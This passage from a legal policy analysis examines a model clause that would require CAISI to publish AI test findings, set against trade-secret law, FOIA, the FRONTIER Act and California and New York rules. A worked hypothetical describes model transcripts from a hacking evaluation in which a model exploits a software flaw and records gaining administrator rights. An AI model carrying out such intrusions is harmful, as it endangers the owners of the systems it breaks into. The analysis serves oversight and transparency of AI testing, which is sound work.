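> 7. CAISI does not have to publish properly classified information. If it withholds a finding for that reason, it must say so publicly and give the finding to the congressional committees that oversee it.
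> 8. This section applies only to models that CAISI first gains access to after the section becomes law.

### The legal problem behind each choice

Paragraph 5 deals with the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905. Under Chrysler, a court has to ask whether Congress contemplated disclosure when it gave an agency its powers, and NIST's founding statute leaves that open to argument. Congress doesn't have to cite § 1905 to authorize disclosure, but a citation would leave a developer very little room to object. Congress could also make the Act inapplicable to the whole test file, as it did for pesticide data. Paragraph 5's narrower wording seems better because the Act would still apply to an employee who leaked Alder's training note.

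Paragraph 1 defines findings to include scores, so CAISI can publish a score without resolving who produced it. The paragraph also settles whether CAISI may name the developer, whose identity courts have sometimes treated as the company's own commercial information.

The definition does not cover the developer's own unpublished tests, which would stay under the existing rules. Congress could include them, as it did for pesticides, and the public would learn more. But developers would then have a stronger claim to compensation and more reason to stop keeping written records.

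Paragraph 2 protects two kinds of material for different reasons. Weights, architecture and training methods are business secrets, so a drafter could reasonably let the developer consent to their publication. Working attack details are dangerous whoever owns them, so the developer's consent should make no difference. Current law protects unclassified attack details poorly, because Exemption 4 covers business information and an attack that CAISI's testers elicited from a model may not qualify. The protection for attack details would therefore make part of the test file more secret than it is under current law.

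"Must" is probably the most important word in paragraph 1 of the clause. If Congress wrote "may" instead, CAISI would have legal authority to publish, but its director would still worry about losing access to the next model, and the White House could still order a pause like the one reported in June 2026. "Must" would make such an order unlawful, except for classified findings. Outsiders could also sue to enforce the duty. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court compel an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, and in FEC v. Akins (1998) the Supreme Court let voters sue over information that a campaign finance law required a group to disclose.

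A duty to publish also has drawbacks. CAISI would have to publish results from weak tests as well as good ones, and a director who feared a result could test fewer models, because the clause doesn't require any testing.

The notice period in paragraph 4 gives the developer time to check the draft for secrets and mistakes. It lasts ten working days, compared with at least 14 for the two waiting periods under the Commerce Department's rule, and it applies even if nobody has filed a FOIA request. It also limits the grounds for objecting, so a developer could not block a finding by showing that it would lose customers if the finding were published. The developer could still ask a judge for an injunction, but would have to argue that the draft contained something from the protected core.

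Without the second sentence of paragraph 5, developers could ask for terms in the access agreement that restore the secrecy the statute removed. The reference to § 3710a matters because that section, the CRADA statute, lets a laboratory director keep joint research results from the public for up to five years. Without that reference, a court might read the two statutes together and let the older, more specific one prevail.

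If the Commerce Department obtained test results through its export-control powers, the secrecy rule in the export-control statute would still apply. Drafters often deal with such conflicts by adding "notwithstanding any other provision of law", but that phrase could also override laws that protect classified or personal information, so it is safer to list each statute being overridden.

Under *Monsanto*, a developer's claim to compensation depends largely on what it could expect when it submitted its material. Paragraph 8 therefore applies only to models submitted after the rule is public. The drawback is that everything CAISI has learned since 2024 stays under the old rules.

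The citation in paragraph 6 is needed because, under the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, a new secrecy statute qualifies under Exemption 3 only if it specifically cites that paragraph of FOIA. The clause also protects the timing in paragraph 3 by preventing a requester from getting a finding before its publication date.

If a statute authorized publication, most readers would no longer need FOIA, which would be an advantage given how FOIA works now. The government received a record 1.7 million requests in one fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Protect Democracy's suit over the White House testing framework produced 132 pages in September 2026, but officials had redacted almost everything in them, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

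Under paragraph 7, officials could still classify hacking scores, and under the current system they might classify most of them. But they would have to disclose that they had done so, and Congress would see the scores. Even that disclosure could reveal something, since readers would guess that a model with a classified score had done well at hacking. A version with stricter secrecy would let officials withhold the disclosure too, but then the public would again not know whether a finding exists.

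### A score and a transcript under the clause

In this example, the clause became law in 2026. CAISI finishes its report on Alder's model on Friday, March 12, 2027, and Alder plans to release the model on March 31.

The score of 64 out of 100 is a finding under paragraph 1. CAISI sends Alder the draft on Monday, March 15. Alder replies by March 22 that the score will frighten customers and that CAISI tested a version with reduced safeguards, which nobody will be able to buy. Alder has not identified anything that paragraph 2 protects. Its second objection is a fair point about accuracy, so CAISI adds a sentence explaining which version it tested. CAISI answers Alder on March 24, the notice period ends on March 29, and CAISI publishes the score on release day. Under the present rules, CAISI could not safely have published the score on its own initiative, and a FOIA request would have taken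 until at least April 7.

The transcripts, however, are not findings, so CAISI has no duty to publish them, and the clause gives it no new power to do so. Suppose a journalist requests them in May, and they include three consecutive messages. In the first, the model reasons about the network by comparing it with a particular kind of exercise from its training. In the second, it issues a command that exploits a software flaw. In the third, it records that it now has administrator rights.

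CAISI would withhold the first message if it reveals a nonpublic training method, and the second because a reader could use it. It would probably have to release the third, since neither reason applies. If a transcript consisted mostly of messages like the first two, the journalist would receive a mostly redacted copy. The public would still learn from CAISI's published findings that the model broke in.

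The first message is the difficult case. A passing mention of an exercise may reveal nothing that competitors don't already know, but Alder would still have every reason to call it a training method. No definition will remove that argument, but the clause confines it to the transcripts, so it need not delay publication of the score.

### The federal bills

The leading federal AI testing bill of 2026 is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* called the most serious bipartisan attempt yet at comprehensive AI legislation. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce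 Committee.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license private evaluators, called independent verification organizations. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The evaluator would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate and would report to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months.

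Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may redact trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risks, public safety, national security or privacy, but only as far as "reasonably necessary". It must describe and justify each redaction. If the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the department has 30 days to review it.

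This design avoids most of the problems with the Trade Secrets Act, because the Act covers disclosures by federal employees and here the company publishes the document about itself. But it also lets the developer decide first what to redact. If the department decides that Alder redacted too much, the relevant sections do not let officials post the missing passage themselves. The Attorney General could sue for a court order or for penalties of up to $1 million a day. The threat of a suit is serious, but Alder might have released its next model by the time a court ruled.

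The FRONTIER Act also requires developers who release a model to publish a report that includes the results of their own assessments of catastrophic risk. They may not knowingly give a false impression in it. That rule would help with selective accounts like those drug companies gave of the FDA's refusal letters. The redaction rule for these reports is looser because it omits the words "reasonably necessary", but developers must send the department an unredacted copy.

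The public might not be able to get that copy, because the bill exempts evaluators' reports and supporting materials held by the department from FOIA. The exemption cites FOIA as a whole instead of the paragraph that the 2009 law requires, so a requester could challenge it, although a judge might well find Congress's meaning clear enough. An unrelated amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June cites the right paragraph and also covers information "derived from" a company's submission if that would reveal what the company submitted. The FRONTIER Act's exemption has no such wording, so it probably would not cover an analysis that Commerce officials wrote themselves.

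The FRONTIER Act would do little for CAISI's existing test files. Its predecessor would have given CAISI a statutory basis and its own funding, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists no such provision in the FRONTIER Act.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took almost the opposite approach in their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over whatever the program needed, which could include weights, code and training data. They could not release a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

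Although the bill grants that access, it contains no rule on publication and doesn't mention FOIA, trade secrets or § 1905. The testing would be classified, and the department would give each developer a formal report on its own system. Within 360 days, Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight, updated yearly, that summarized the results. The public might learn nothing new, even though the government would know far more than it does now. After Argus Leader, Exemption 4 would still protect a developer's documents even though the developer had to supply them.

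The third proposal is the draft that Anthropic circulated and Politico published in October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on September 29, with some penalties left blank. Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the draft a translation of the company's policy ideas into legislative language, in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

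Under the draft, outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days, and the largest developers would publish safety plans. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain disasters would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The paper behind the draft, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommends that developers test their models and publish a summary of the results. As under the FRONTIER Act, then, the public would hear about a model's dangers mainly from the company that made it.

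Critics have focused on other parts of the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. This objection also applies to publication, because a summary from an evaluator that competes for business by being lenient may have little value, even if the developer posts it promptly.

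| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department | Licensed private evaluators | CAISI |
| Must developers give access? | Yes | Yes, the largest ones | No |
| Who publishes the findings | Nobody has to | The developer | CAISI |
| Who decides what to leave out | No rule | The developer, then Commerce if an official objects | CAISI, then a court if the developer sues |
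| FOIA | Ordinary exemptions | Evaluators' reports exempt | Protected core exempt |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal testing role (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

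### California and New York

The redaction rules in the FRONTIER Act closely follow California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their new models. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The federal bill would also give that text to the government.

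SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law exempts both from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. The public gets an annual summary of incidents that leaves out developers' names.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also let developers redact trade secrets from their published safety protocols. State officials could see a version with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. New York's general public-records law is more favorable to requesters than Exemption 4, because an agency that withholds commercial information has to show that disclosure would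 substantially injure the company's competitive position. But its exemption for commercial information also covers information "derived from" what a company supplied, so a company might use it to keep some of the state's own analysis confidential.

Neither state tests models itself under these laws, so neither has had to decide whether officials may publish a score over a developer's objection. The FRONTIER Act would displace much of what the two laws require. It would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports, and Trahan's office names both laws as targets of that provision.

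### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, creates no legal duty to publish anything because its commitments are voluntary.

The Accord could not authorize CAISI to publish business secrets either. It is neither a statute nor a regulation issued under one, so it would fail the Supreme Court's test in Chrysler for the same reasons the presidential order in that case did. If a company promised under the Accord to let CAISI publish its score, CAISI could still use the promise as consent.

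### Whether publication would drive developers away

The main objection to the model clause is that developers would stop cooperating. Testing is voluntary, including under the White House framework for hacking tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A developer that expected a bad score could decline the test, and the government would then know less than it does when results are kept secret. A developer could also take part but tell CAISI as little as possible.

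The reasoning behind this objection is plausible, though the evidence is thin. Nuclear plant employees would surely have been more guarded if INPO's reports had been public. But no published study appears to have measured whether publication makes AI developers cooperate less, and the judge in the hearing aid case found no concrete evidence for a similar prediction about manufacturers.

Some evidence suggests that developers will keep cooperating with government testers who publish unflattering results. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with CAISI after it published unflattering findings about their models in 2024, and face recognition companies keep submitting software that NIST ranks by name. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has asked for a stronger CAISI that would be the government's leading institution for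 evaluating advanced models. But CAISI has not yet published, over an American developer's objection, a finding that an unreleased model is dangerous, so we can't infer much from these cases about how a developer would respond to one.

The usual reply is that access should be mandatory. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow, and that independent audits should be compulsory. Under a law like Hawley and Blumenthal's, a developer that refused to take part would face fines of at least $365 million a year and could not lawfully release its model, so few would refuse. Pesticide makers accepted similar terms after 1978, which is decent evidence that companies will tolerate publication when the alternative is losing the market, although AI developers have never needed the government's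 permission to sell.

Mandatory access would also give a CAISI director less reason to soften or withhold findings, because the director would no longer depend on developers' goodwill.

But Congress can compel a company to deliver weights and documents much more easily than it can make the company helpful. A cooperative engineer might have quickly solved the tool and formatting problems in the early version of o1. If the engineer had been told to answer only the questions asked, the testers might have kept struggling, and the model would have scored below its real ability. If CAISI then had to publish that score, the government would be giving the public false reassurance.

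The FRONTIER Act offers a partial remedy. Its evaluators could demand access to a developer's staff as well as its records, and would have to describe any material limits on their access in the report. It would be sensible to add the same disclosure rule to the model clause so that readers could see how much help CAISI had received, although the rule wouldn't make developers help.

Candor is even harder to protect. An engineer who admitted to a weakness might lead CAISI to the test that the model fails worst, and CAISI would have to publish that result, even though the clause would keep the admission and the developer's internal memos out of the published findings. The developer's lawyers would therefore probably advise engineers to hand over everything the law required and volunteer nothing else.
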